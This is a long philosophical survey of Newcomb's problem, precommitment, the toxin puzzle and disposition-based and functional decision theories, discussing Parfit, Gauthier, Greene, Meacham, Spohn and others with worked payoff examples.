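Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other. A reader of his post replied that people reward trustworthiness every day, whereas demons who punish it are rare. Schwarz answered that ordinary people also care about honesty and their reputations, so their choices may not have the payoffs of a Newcomb problem. The reader seems right that a trustworthy character is usually an advantage. That is a reason to become trustworthy, but someone could keep every promise and still take both boxes from a predictor to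 whom they had promised nothing.

### Contracts, habits and rewritten rules

Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding". It might be an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan, or the willpower to carry out a plan when the time comes. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent who is sure to follow CDT on Saturday, because one-boxing would violate CDT. Such an agent has to change the payoffs, their own character or their decision rule.

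An external precommitment, such as a contract that gives a friend $2,000 if the woman takes both boxes, changes the payoffs. This method suits people who know what is best for them but doubt their resolve. The penalty multiplied by the chance that the friend will collect it has to exceed $1,000, so a $2,000 contract is useless if the friend would let her off half the time. The method also fails if the predictor never learns of the contract. A predictor who looks only at her height and her philosophy courses will still leave the opaque box empty.

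A habit or trait of character can work without a contract or a witness. She might practise by keeping small promises to herself until breaking one feels unthinkable. But habits take time to form, and she has only until Friday. A habit built on promises to get up early or skip dessert may also fail when she could take an extra $1,000.

Habits can also be too crude. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two men on a desert island, one of whom plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other man makes himself disposed to ignore threats, which is his best hope of staying free. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A disposition with an exception for such cases might have been less effective at the start, since the bomber would have known what to threaten.

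The woman could instead try to change her decision rule, so that on Saturday she believes that one-boxing is rational. Parfit doubts that this is easy. People can't usually adopt a belief just because it would be useful, and they may need drugs or hypnosis, which have their own drawbacks. Under CDT, she also has reason on Monday to become someone who one-boxes only if the predictor examined her after the change, since one-boxing for a predictor who examined her on Sunday would just lose her $1,000. An ordinary person can't change their dispositions so precisely. If hypnosis convinces her that one-boxing is right, she will probably do it for both predictors. And if she is good at philosophy, the argument for two-boxing may persuade her again on Saturday.

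The simplest method would be for her to decide on Thursday night to take one box. If the predictor can detect intentions, that intention would earn her the million without a contract, training or hypnosis, but she may not be able to form it.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983) isolates this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind.

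It is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. If your plan at midnight is to form the intention and then not drink, you don't intend to drink. You might resign yourself to really drinking, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But you already know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill.

Kavka's contract rules out the obvious ways to make yourself intend to drink. You can't arrange that, if you don't drink, someone will kill you or your fortune will go to a political party you hate. Nor can you have a hypnotist implant the intention or arrange to forget the facts. Kavka also has you look for evidence that earlier winners drank, in the hope that the case will resemble Newcomb's problem, but either there were no earlier winners or they drank less often than the losers.

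Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. You have strong reasons to intend to drink the toxin but none to drink it, and only reasons to drink it can support the intention. Similarly, a reward for believing that the earth is flat doesn't make it any easier to believe. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention just by deciding to. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, points out that if reasons for intending could produce both the intention and the act, it would be wrong to define an intentional act as one done for a reason.

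Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out the similarity between Kavka's case and Newcomb's problem. On Thursday, a woman who follows CDT expects that on Saturday she will have a reason worth $1,000 to take both boxes and no reason to take only one. If Kavka is right, she can't form an intention to take one box merely because having that intention would pay. Someone who follows EDT can form it, because she expects to regard the evidence about the million as a reason when she chooses. Deciding in advance to take one box is therefore impossible for most of the people who need to do so, since the people who can do it easily would have taken one box anyway.

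Nonideal agents have some ways around this. In Kavka's view, when reasons to intend conflict with reasons to act, something has to give way, possibly the agent's accurate beliefs. A man who confuses the times and thinks he must drink to be paid can form the intention, and he will get a million dollars and a day of illness. Kavka also allows that people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves could form the intention. They have a reason to drink, since they would hate to break their word. Similarly, a woman who would pay more than $1,000 to avoid breaking a resolution can sincerely resolve to take one box. But she must already care that much, since she can't start just because it would be profitable.

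### When to plan around a lapse

The trained woman expects to lapse one time in twenty. If she takes this into account, she may be planning sensibly or making excuses for herself in advance. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* examines choices in which the best course has two steps, both up to the agent, but taking the first without the second is worse than taking neither. For example, a man ought to ring his mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but he expects from experience that he will say something cruel once they are talking. White thinks it can be right for him to send an email instead.

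Berislav Marušić would call the man's prediction "epistemic evasion", because what he says to his mother is up to him, and so he should decide to be kind instead of predicting that he won't be. White replies that the man can accept full responsibility for what he would say on the phone and still doubt that a decision he makes now would last through the conversation. That seems right, since the man would also be evading his fault if he pretended that he could remove it by resolving to be better.

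But some self-predictions are excuses. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he does it now, while it will impress some popular people. Another man orders an extra-cheese pizza on the first day of his diet because he never keeps to diets. White thinks both men rely on the wrong reasons, even though a simple expected-value calculation may favor their choices. The email spares the mother's feelings, which is also why a kind call would be better than a cruel one. But loyalty already required Pierre to give up impressing people, and his unreliability can't make impressing them a good reason again. White proposes that expected failure can justify a second-best course only through reasons that don't compete with the best course.

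This constraint applies to Newcomb's problem if the agent thinks she ought to carry out her plan to one-box. Someone who accepts CDT doesn't regard taking both boxes as a failing, so she has nothing to excuse. Suppose the predictor forecasts acts with 90 percent accuracy, and the woman fears that the sight of $1,000 will tempt her. She may then supplement her training with a contract that penalizes her for taking both boxes. The contract protects her chance of the million, which is also her reason for taking one box. But if she skips the training because she will probably take both boxes anyway and would rather keep the $10,000, she is reasoning like the man with the pizza.

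White's constraint and expected utility usually agree on whether the woman should train, because the prize is so large. White similarly says that confessing may matter so much that Green, a criminal standing outside a police station, should go in even though he expects to lose his nerve. The two standards disagree about the woman only if she is nearly certain to lapse. If she had a 1 percent chance of following her training, she could expect $98,990 after paying for it, less than the $101,000 she can expect without it. Under White's constraint, she still couldn't count the money saved as a reason to skip the training. This seems too strict, since few people would blame her for refusing to spend $10,000 on a plan that will fail 99 times in 100. White could reply that if the odds are that bad, taking one box may not be up to her.

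White is less sure about precautions that cost something only if the agent fails. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack, because she will probably relapse and the pack would then save her $10. Throwing it away would make a relapse less likely, and White is inclined to think she should give little weight to the $10. He admits that ordinary expected value might explain this equally well. The $2,000 contract has the same structure. The woman has a 5 percent chance of lapsing, so signing has an expected cost of $100. If she refused to sign for that reason, she would be protecting herself against the cost of a lapse by making one more likely.

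### Rational to acquire, irrational to follow

Suppose the training succeeds and the woman takes one box on Saturday. Causal theorists approve of what she did on Monday but not of what she does on Saturday. Parfit defends this kind of divided verdict with an example based on Thomas Schelling's work. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and may kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile the man, still drugged, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

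Taking the drug was rational. Burning the manuscripts does no good, because the robber already knows that the drug works, and Parfit thinks it would be absurd to call the burning rational merely because it results from a useful state of mind. That state protects the family, and the acts it causes are unwelcome side effects. Gauthier disagreed, holding that acting on an advantageous disposition is itself rational.

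One-boxing on Saturday is a side effect in the same sense, because the predictor has already responded to the disposition. It is much milder, since the woman loses $1,000 and harms nobody. Parfit also argues that in cases like hers nobody can act rationally throughout. If she leaves her disposition alone, she makes a mistake on Monday that costs her $789,050 on average. If she changes it, she will probably act irrationally on Saturday and lose $1,000. A theory on which she should do what is best for her can consistently imply that she should accept the second mistake to avoid the first.

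According to Morton, Weirich similarly thinks that in some of these cases the decision that accords with the disposition may be rational even though the act it leads to is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of evaluating an act. Conditional rationality takes the agent's present circumstances as given, including any earlier mistakes that led to them. Nonconditional rationality counts those mistakes against the act. The table applies the two standards to three people, assuming CDT is correct.

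| Person | Conditional verdict on the act | Nonconditional verdict on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Had no warning, takes both boxes | rational | rational |
| Had a warning but did not prepare, takes both boxes | rational | the failure to prepare counts against it |
| Prepared, takes one box | irrational | irrational |

The distinction is most useful for the person in the second row. Causal theorists can admit that she should have prepared, and that a fully rational person would not be in her position, while maintaining that she now does the right thing. The distinction doesn't help with the woman in the third row. She made no earlier mistake, so it makes no difference whether earlier mistakes count under the standard used to judge her. Causal theorists need Parfit's point about side effects to explain how flawless preparation can lead to an irrational act.

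### Whether the division is stable

A disposition that is best on Monday may not be best on Saturday. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) discusses an argument of this form by Mark Vorobej about nuclear deterrence. Before an attack, a country does best to be disposed to retaliate, because this may prevent the attack. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation would only add to the deaths, so the country does best to lose the disposition. In Newcomb's problem, the woman would gain $1,000 by losing her one-boxing disposition on Friday night, and she should drop it if doing so has no drawbacks. Both she and a good predictor can foresee this on Monday.

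The divided verdict therefore requires a disposition that the agent either cannot get rid of or could get rid of only at a cost greater than the $1,000 she would gain. An ideal agent who can revise any attitude instantly and effortlessly could have trouble keeping such a disposition, unless they could also bind themselves. A stubborn person with ordinary habits would find it easier to keep, and in this unusual case that limitation is worth nearly $800,000.

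But if the disposition is too strong, it is no longer clear that she makes a choice on Saturday. MacIntosh considers treating a disposition as a mere mechanism, like a dead man's switch, that causes behaviour whatever the agent then prefers. Schwarz describes a bound agent as an automaton who carries out a plan and decides nothing. Such an agent makes no irrational decision to criticise, so Schwarz can hold that a rational agent might end up one-boxing although no one can rationally decide to. Parfit is harsher and holds that if the man on the island can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, and only his own disposition stops him, his refusal is still irrational, though he may deserve less criticism for it.

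Schwarz's description fits someone under deep hypnosis, but not the trained woman, who thinks about the boxes on Saturday and takes both one time in twenty. Her act is up to her in the ordinary sense, so it makes sense to ask whether it is rational.

Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reject the separation between the earlier state and the later act. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to continue after the ball has left the club. In their view, a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and this coherence links the choice to the forecast, so the usual argument for two-boxing fails. But the comparison can also support the other side. If a golfer could stop the club just after impact without having swung any differently, the ball would land in the same place. Golfers aim for a follow-through because doing so improves the swing before impact.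 Similarly, the woman has good reason on Monday to aim at one-boxing on Saturday, although the act itself puts no money in the box.

MacIntosh's own solution removes the division by changing what the agent wants. He argues that if a person would better satisfy her present preferences by having different ones, it is rational for her to acquire those and then act on them. Suppose the training makes the woman care so much about keeping her resolutions that breaking one would bother her more than losing $1,000. On Saturday, one-boxing would then have the higher expected utility for her, so CDT would recommend it and she would be rational on both days.

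This kind of training is an internal precommitment, since it changes her payoffs just as the contract with her friend would. Many people seem to acquire a reliable character this way. But if the training changes only her behaviour, so that on Saturday she still wants nothing but money and takes one box out of habit, Parfit's divided verdict applies to her.

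## Whether a good disposition makes its act rational

Causal theorists such as Parfit approve of the woman's training on Monday but not of the one-boxing it leads to on Saturday. David Gauthier rejected this combination of judgments in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. Others have since developed the idea in different ways, and on most of these views a person who does best by being a one-boxer should take one box, even though the predictor has already filled it or left it empty.

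### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if and only if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. His main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. MacIntosh (1989) explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that a straightforward maximiser always defects, because defecting is better whatever the other player does, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she recognises as another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else.

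Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. When everyone's disposition is visible, a constrained maximiser gets 3 with another constrained maximiser and 1 with a straightforward maximiser, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 with everyone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and then rational to cooperate.

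Ordinary people are harder to read. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and that two of them recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. With probability q, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one of her own kind and cooperates. The average payoffs are then

Constrained: ½ × (3p + (1 − p)) + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 + p − ½q

Straightforward: ½ × (4q + (1 − q)) + ½ × 1 = 1 + 1½q

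so the constrained disposition is better when p is more than twice q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, it earns 1.85 against 1.15. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, it earns 1.4 against 1.6. By Gauthier's criterion, then, poor judges of character may be rational to defect against everyone.

The two boxes work in the same way, since a predictor who reads dispositions well will usually reward a reliable one-boxer.

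### When to assess the disposition

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) restates Gauthier's view in terms of plans. On this version, an agent should carry out the later steps of a plan if following that plan had the highest expected utility at some earlier time. But Gauthier does not specify which earlier time. If the predictor examines a woman on Friday, her best plan as of Thursday is to one-box, but as of Friday night it is to two-box.

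Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises Gauthier's theory by specifying when to assess an agent's dispositions. Fisher assesses them at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity before the choice for them to form in the normal way. In Newcomb's problem, he places this point before anything in the story happens, so a woman who first hears of the predictor on Saturday should still take one box. The theory also permits smoking in the medical case, since no disposition the agent might have acquired would have changed their genes. It has more trouble with a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born, because the critical point then seems to come too late.

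Fisher thinks that intuitions about particular cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. This test is promising if people call each other irrational mainly to change how they behave in future, but someone asking what to do on Saturday is using the notion for a different purpose.

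Edward McClennen's 1990 theory is a version of resolute choice, which Bermúdez criticised. It assesses a plan at the time the agent resolves to follow it. If the woman hears about the test on Monday, she can resolve to one-box and then do so. If she hears about it on Saturday, she has made no resolution, so under McClennen's theory, as under CDT, she should take both boxes.

Meacham removes the need for an actual resolution. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. His "cohesive" decision theory tells agents to do whatever the best such strategy prescribes, where the value of a strategy CS is

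CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here w is a possible world and ic is the agent's initial credences, which Meacham prefers to understand as the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence. The colon can be read causally or evidentially. Agents following this theory act as they would have bound themselves to act, but they don't need foresight or willpower to do it. What they have learned still affects how they act, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of information.

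Greene objects to both readings. On the evidential reading, the theory implies that one should not smoke in the medical case, since a strategy of not smoking is a sign of good genes. On the causal reading, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the prediction is still to come, so the agent has to consider how likely that would be if they knew nothing about the date. Suppose that a man with no evidence would think today equally likely to be any day of a hundred-year life, and that the predictor is almost perfect. If the prediction took place on his fortieth day of life, the theory implies that he should one-box. If it took place on his thirtieth, the chance that it is still to come is below one in a thousand, and the theory implies that he should two-box. It is hard to believe that a difference of ten days in infancy could change what he should do.

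### Two transparent boxes

Greene's own approach is to find out which decision theories bring their followers the best results, and then look for principles. He calls theories that meet this test "success-first". He argues that EDT does not meet it, because its followers' success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise.

His example is Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The choice then gives the agent no further evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the million-dollar box empty.

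Some agents would take both boxes only if they saw that the opaque one was empty. Any forecast about them would come true, and Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor leaves the box empty for them. So suppose the predictor fills the box only if it predicts that a person would leave the $1,000 whatever they saw, and that it identifies people's policies correctly 90 percent of the time.

| Policy | Average winnings |
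|---|---|
| Take both boxes, whatever they hold | $101,000 |
| Leave the $1,000, whatever the opaque box holds | $900,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 only if the opaque box is full | $100,900 |

People who always leave the $1,000 can ask followers of both EDT and CDT why they aren't rich. But one time in ten, their policy requires them to look at an empty box and a box containing $1,000, and walk away with nothing. According to Greene, Arntzenius calls people who favour one-boxing here "insane".

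Greene explains the disagreement by comparing decision theory to experimental science. An experimenter testing the effects of acts would hold fixed everything the act doesn't influence, including the contents of the boxes, and would find that two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. An experimenter testing the effects of decision theories would assign people a theory before the prediction, let the predictor examine them, and compare their winnings. Those with a theory that recommends one-boxing would usually get the million. Causal theorists can accept both results, since both concern cause and effect. In the medical case the two experiments agree, because neither the act nor the theory affects anyone's genes, so people who refrain only lose the pleasure of smoking.

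Greene thinks the second experiment should determine what is rational because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a hindrance. People can fail through false beliefs, poor abilities or bad luck, but among people equal in these respects, he thinks the most rational should tend to do best.

His approach also suggests how to study agents with limited reasoning. The experimenter leaves in the effects of false beliefs and slow thinking, which would be removed for an ideal agent, and asks which theory produces the best results on average over a specified set of problems with a time limit. A crude rule that tired people can follow might then beat a subtle one that they usually get wrong. Greene points out that the same experiment on acts would show no difference, because an act has the same results no matter who chooses it or how.

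### Spohn's early decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that blaming the predictor for rewarding irrationality sounded self-pitying. To justify one-boxing, he includes the agent's decision in the causal model as an event separate from the act.

1. The usual model contains the act, the prediction and the money. The act has no influence on the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing.
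2. The act has a cause, which is the agent's decision. Spohn counts the beliefs and desires behind the decision as part of it.
3. If the agent has already decided when the predictor examines them, the decision can influence the prediction as well as the act.
4. Deciding to one-box then makes the million more likely, by ordinary forward causation.
5. The agent should therefore decide to one-box, and later simply do it.

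Eells also included the decision in his model, but there an earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction. In Spohn's model, the decision is the common cause. With the standard prizes, CDT favours deciding to one-box if that decision raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

Spohn illustrates this by changing the smoking case so that the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke.

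Spohn finds the argument even more convincing for the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire asks for an early decision. Being decided by midnight, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent gets the money and drinks the toxin the next day. Kavka asked whether anyone can decide this way while knowing that the drinking itself will do no good. Spohn's model shows why the agent would benefit from deciding this way, but an agent who can't help reconsidering in the morning will still find it hard to do so.

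In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes too late to decide before the prediction. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, just as most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does seem weak for anyone who is undecided on Saturday. If the woman can still go either way, her decision comes after the prediction, and the first model applies. If she can't, she is learning something about herself, and there is no decision left to which CDT could apply.

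### MacIntosh's objection to the step

Gauthier wanted a constrained maximiser's cooperation to be rational, voluntary and constrained. MacIntosh argues that it can't be all three, whether her disposition is a mechanism or a new preference. A mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion implanted by a hypnotist, would make her cooperate whatever she wants at the time. She wouldn't be cooperating because she prefers to, so it is unclear how her act could be voluntary or rational. If her disposition is instead a new preference for cooperating with people like herself, then cooperating is what she now most wants to do, and she is no longer constraining herself.

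Gauthier could reply that an act is rational because of the disposition behind it, even if another act would satisfy the agent's preferences better. MacIntosh answers with an argument similar to Vorobej's about deterrence. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, the second player would do better to switch to a disposition to defect once the first has cooperated. Defecting is then rational by Gauthier's own principle.

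To prevent this, Gauthier has to assume the disposition is permanent. But MacIntosh says permanence explains only why the second player will cooperate. He would say she rationally arranged for herself to act irrationally, which is the verdict Gauthier wanted to avoid.

This is a strong objection to Gauthier because he also defines practical rationality as satisfying one's present preferences. It has less force against Meacham and Greene because neither tells agents to look for the best disposition again at each moment, so the option of switching doesn't arise. They have to defend their choice of when to assess strategies or theories, but they don't contradict themselves.

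| View | What it evaluates | When | Advice to someone who first hears of the predictor on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | the act | at the choice | two-box |
| Gauthier | the disposition | at an earlier time he leaves open | depends on that time |
| Fisher | the disposition | at the critical point | one-box |
| McClennen | the agent's own resolution | when the agent made it | two-box |
| Meacham | a strategy for every problem | before any evidence | one-box, unless the causal version puts the prediction too early |
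| Greene | the decision theory | from when the agent could adopt it | one-box |
| Spohn | the decision | when the agent becomes decided | one-box, if already committed |

### Rewards for irrationality

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues against the same step with cases in which people benefit from being irrational. A demon might scan people's brains and torture everyone above a low level of rationality. People would have good reason to fall below that level, but the foolish things they then did would still be irrational.

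The post's main example is a variation on Parfit's island, in which Tom threatens to set off a bomb unless his neighbour Joe shines his shoes. Joe takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats. This works until Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him again, and the bomb kills them both.

Readers of the post replied that the demon punishes a way of thinking, whatever choices it leads to, while Newcomb's predictor cares only about the choice. Greene turns this into a condition on fair tests of a decision theory, which is that the rewards can't depend on the theory itself. Similarly, poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. For the same reason, he rejects the familiar complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people for being likely to one-box, whatever their reasons.

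That handles the demon case but not Joe's, since Tom responds to what Joe would do. Suppose Joe loses 1 unit of utility each time he shines shoes and a million if he dies. Without the pill, Tom would threaten him 10,000 times. With it, there is one chance in a thousand of a single fatal glitch. The pill saves Joe 10,000 units, against an expected loss of 1,000. An exception for glitches would have been safer, but if Tom could see the exception, he could fake a glitch. So the best disposition has no exception, and on Gauthier's original view Joe is rational to let the bomb go off.

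Gauthier later weakened his position. According to Greene, by 1993 he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if they had never committed to the plan. On this view, Joe should give in, because he would have been better off if he had never taken the pill and had ended up shining shoes. The woman who trained for the predictor and got the million should still take one box, because without the training she would probably have had $1,000.

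Greene objects that Gauthier's revised view works for assurances but fails for threats. If Tom knows that Joe will give in, Tom has no reason to stop. The same problem arises with the transparent boxes. An agent who sees an empty box would be better off if they had never planned to leave the $1,000, so on the revised view they should take it. Their policy is then the one in the last row of the table of policies, with average winnings of $100,900. Gauthier seems right about Joe, but anyone who agrees with him must give up the claim that the most successful disposition always makes its acts rational.

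### Why two-boxers aren't rich

A simpler argument is that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer, so two-boxing must be a mistake. Meacham thinks that if one theory's followers generally end up richer than another's, that is at least some reason to prefer the first theory.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers for the two-boxers that, whether or not the million is waiting, "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it". Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this reply by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this doesn't show who chooses better, because the two groups had different options.

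Comparing winnings is therefore fair only if people's circumstances are alike except in what their choices make a difference to. A causal theorist holds that the choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box, so one-boxers and two-boxers are in different circumstances and the comparison is unfair. An evidential theorist can say that the choice does make a difference in the sense that matters, since it changes how likely the million is. So the argument from wealth will persuade only people who have already rejected CDT. Lewis, too, regarded the debate as a standoff.

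Some causal theorists try to turn the argument from wealth against EDT. Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor says whether the bettor will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees every time, gaining $7 on average over the series. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time, because they would rather win $2 than $1 if told they will win, and rather lose $1 than $2 if told they will lose. They lose $7 on average. Wells offers another problem in which, he argues, the argument from wealth is sound and counts against EDT.

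In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they have. This measure fits Wells's distinction and leaves the million out of the comparison, since neither choice creates it. One-boxers will object that using this measure already assumes that only causal influence counts.

*Two-boxing is irrational* instead challenges two-boxers to say what they are trying to achieve. A woman who has decided to two-box expects to leave with $1,000. Her aim can't be to get as much as possible, because she still believes that if she takes one box she will get a million. She can only say that she wants more than she would get by one-boxing. The paper allows that such an aim can justify an act, but only if it gives rise to a further aim that doesn't compare the result with what would have happened. For example,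 a businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made, and who thinks that would be $1 million, has the further aim of making more than $1 million. The two-boxer thinks the opaque box is empty, so her further aim is only to get more than nothing, and one-boxing would also give her that.

This makes the two-boxer's position sound stranger than it is. She sees $1,000 she can add to whatever she already has, and adding it seems an ordinary aim. She can hold that aim before she decides, and it doesn't depend on which box she expects to be full.

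Greene's version of the argument avoids the dispute about circumstances. If people have their theories before the prediction, differences in their opportunities are effects of those theories, not just luck. The dinner isn't a counterexample, because the host rewards people for the theory itself. But this comparison ranks theories rather than acts. A causal theorist can agree that a one-boxing theory is the best one to have on Thursday and still ask why that makes one-boxing rational on Saturday.

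### Enforcing a theory on everyone

Many writers say that one decision theory performs better than another but don't define performance. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes measuring it by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker made everyone in a population follow the theory, perhaps through education.

For Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. The score of a theory is x times the probability that people following it two-box, plus z times the probability that the predictor expects them to one-box. Suppose that EDT leads everyone to one-box and CDT leads everyone to two-box. Let Δ be the amount by which enforcing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT then has the higher score if

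Δ < x / z

which is 0.001 with the standard prizes. The result depends on whether the predictor would respond to the change in people's theories. Sjölander contrasts facts such as age, sex and education with signs that a person's theory might affect, such as eye movements or brain activity. In the table, the first predictor detects people's theories with 90 percent accuracy, and the second fills half the boxes whatever theory people follow.

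| Predictor | Average if everyone follows EDT | Average if everyone follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to people's theories | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Does not respond to them | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Neal's predictor, which uses statistics about groups, could belong in either row, depending on when it gathers its data. If schools began teaching EDT after the predictor had gathered its data, the boxes would stay as they were and each pupil would lose $1,000. If the predictor then gathered new data, it would find one-boxers in every group and fill nearly every box.

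Sjölander also proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT when people have correct beliefs about the population and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. The smoking case meets the second condition, but Newcomb's problem doesn't, because the theory can influence the prediction directly. Sjölander gives another example of a direct effect, in which following CDT makes people so introspective that they become unhappy. CDT might then get a lower score even if it always recommended the best act.

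Few people would call an act irrational because thinking about it made someone miserable. A causal theorist can likewise deny that the million makes an act rational, since the million also comes from the theory and not from the act. Sjölander's score is a good way for a policy-maker to decide what to teach, but it doesn't settle what a pupil should do once the predictor has finished. It also gives opposite rankings for two predictors who may look the same to the person choosing.

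### Unreliable and unchosen dispositions

The trained woman follows her disposition 95 percent of the time. Suppose that on Saturday she lapses and takes both boxes. For a causal theorist, the lapse is rational. Gauthier would presumably call it irrational, but that depends on which dispositions he compares. If the predictor can't foresee lapses, the most profitable disposition would be one that the predictor mistakes for one-boxing but that always leads to two-boxing, and Gauthier's criterion would make acting on it rational. If the predictor can foresee the act, lapses lose her far more money than they gain. Gauthier's view therefore supports one-boxing only for people who can't fool the predictor.

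Unreliable agents raise a different problem for Meacham. He mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to drink if she goes there. The best strategy for her to follow would be to go and not drink. EDT recommends staying at home, because it takes into account that she would be likely to drink. Meacham notes that ranking strategies by how good it would be to follow them ignores this likely failure. Cohesive theory ranks strategies this way, so it seems to recommend that she go to the bar. Greene can avoid this problem by testing theories on people who sometimes fail to follow them. Such people will do better with a theory that recommends staying away from bars than with one that recommends going and not drinking.

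People do not choose many of their dispositions. A man whose parents raised him to refuse easy money, and who has never thought about predictors, might leave the $1,000 without hesitating and find a million in the opaque box. Gauthier can call this act rational, since his criterion requires only that the disposition be the best one to have, however the man acquired it. Spohn can say that the man was committed all along. On McClennen's view, nothing justifies leaving the $1,000, because the man has made no resolution. A causal theorist would say that the man was lucky to have been raised this way, but made a small mistake by leaving the $1,000.

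The man's neighbour, whose parents taught him never to leave money on a table, hears about the boxes on Saturday and takes both. By Gauthier's criterion he has a bad disposition, although he never had a reason or an opportunity to change it. Greene starts his experiments when a person could adopt a decision theory. If the neighbour never could, the experiment would test his upbringing rather than his rationality. He can at least follow CDT's advice, since he can still take the $1,000 but can't change how he was raised.

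## Agents and predictors with limited computing power

Most attempts to justify one-boxing by a good disposition rely on an earlier time when the agent had that disposition or could have acquired it. Functional decision theory (FDT) is instead based on the calculation the agent does when choosing. If the predictor has already done the same calculation, the result determines both the choice and the prediction. An agent with limited computing power may know everything else about the situation without knowing that result.

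### Facts that follow from what one knows

A person can know how to compute pi without knowing whether its millionth decimal digit is even. The definition of pi settles the answer, so the person lacks only the time to work it out. This is called logical uncertainty. A credence of one half that the digit is even seems sensible, but the standard probability calculus rules this out by requiring certainty about every mathematical truth.

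Logical uncertainty can link events that don't influence each other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 should expect the other to display it too, because both are computing the same sum. If both calculators happened to be pink, that would be a coincidence, and painting one green would be no reason to expect the other to change color.

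An agent's way of deciding is a calculation, and the agent doesn't know its result until it ends. If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the agent's uncertainty about the forecast is largely uncertainty about that same result. An ideal agent who reasons instantly would know at once what they were going to do, so EDT couldn't assign a value to the alternative.

### FDT's rule and calculation

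FDT grew out of two earlier theories. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), an agent chooses the policy (a rule for responding to every possible observation) that looked best before the agent observed anything. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of the abstract computation it is carrying out.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain FDT with causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both the act and the forecast. To evaluate an act under CDT, one sets the act and recalculates only what lies downstream of it, so the forecast stays as it was. The graph for FDT replaces the predisposition with the output of the agent's decision function, and one sets that output instead. Both the act and the forecast then change.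 If F is the agent's decision function, x is its input and o is a possible outcome,

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(act = a), x) × u(o)

FDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × u(o)

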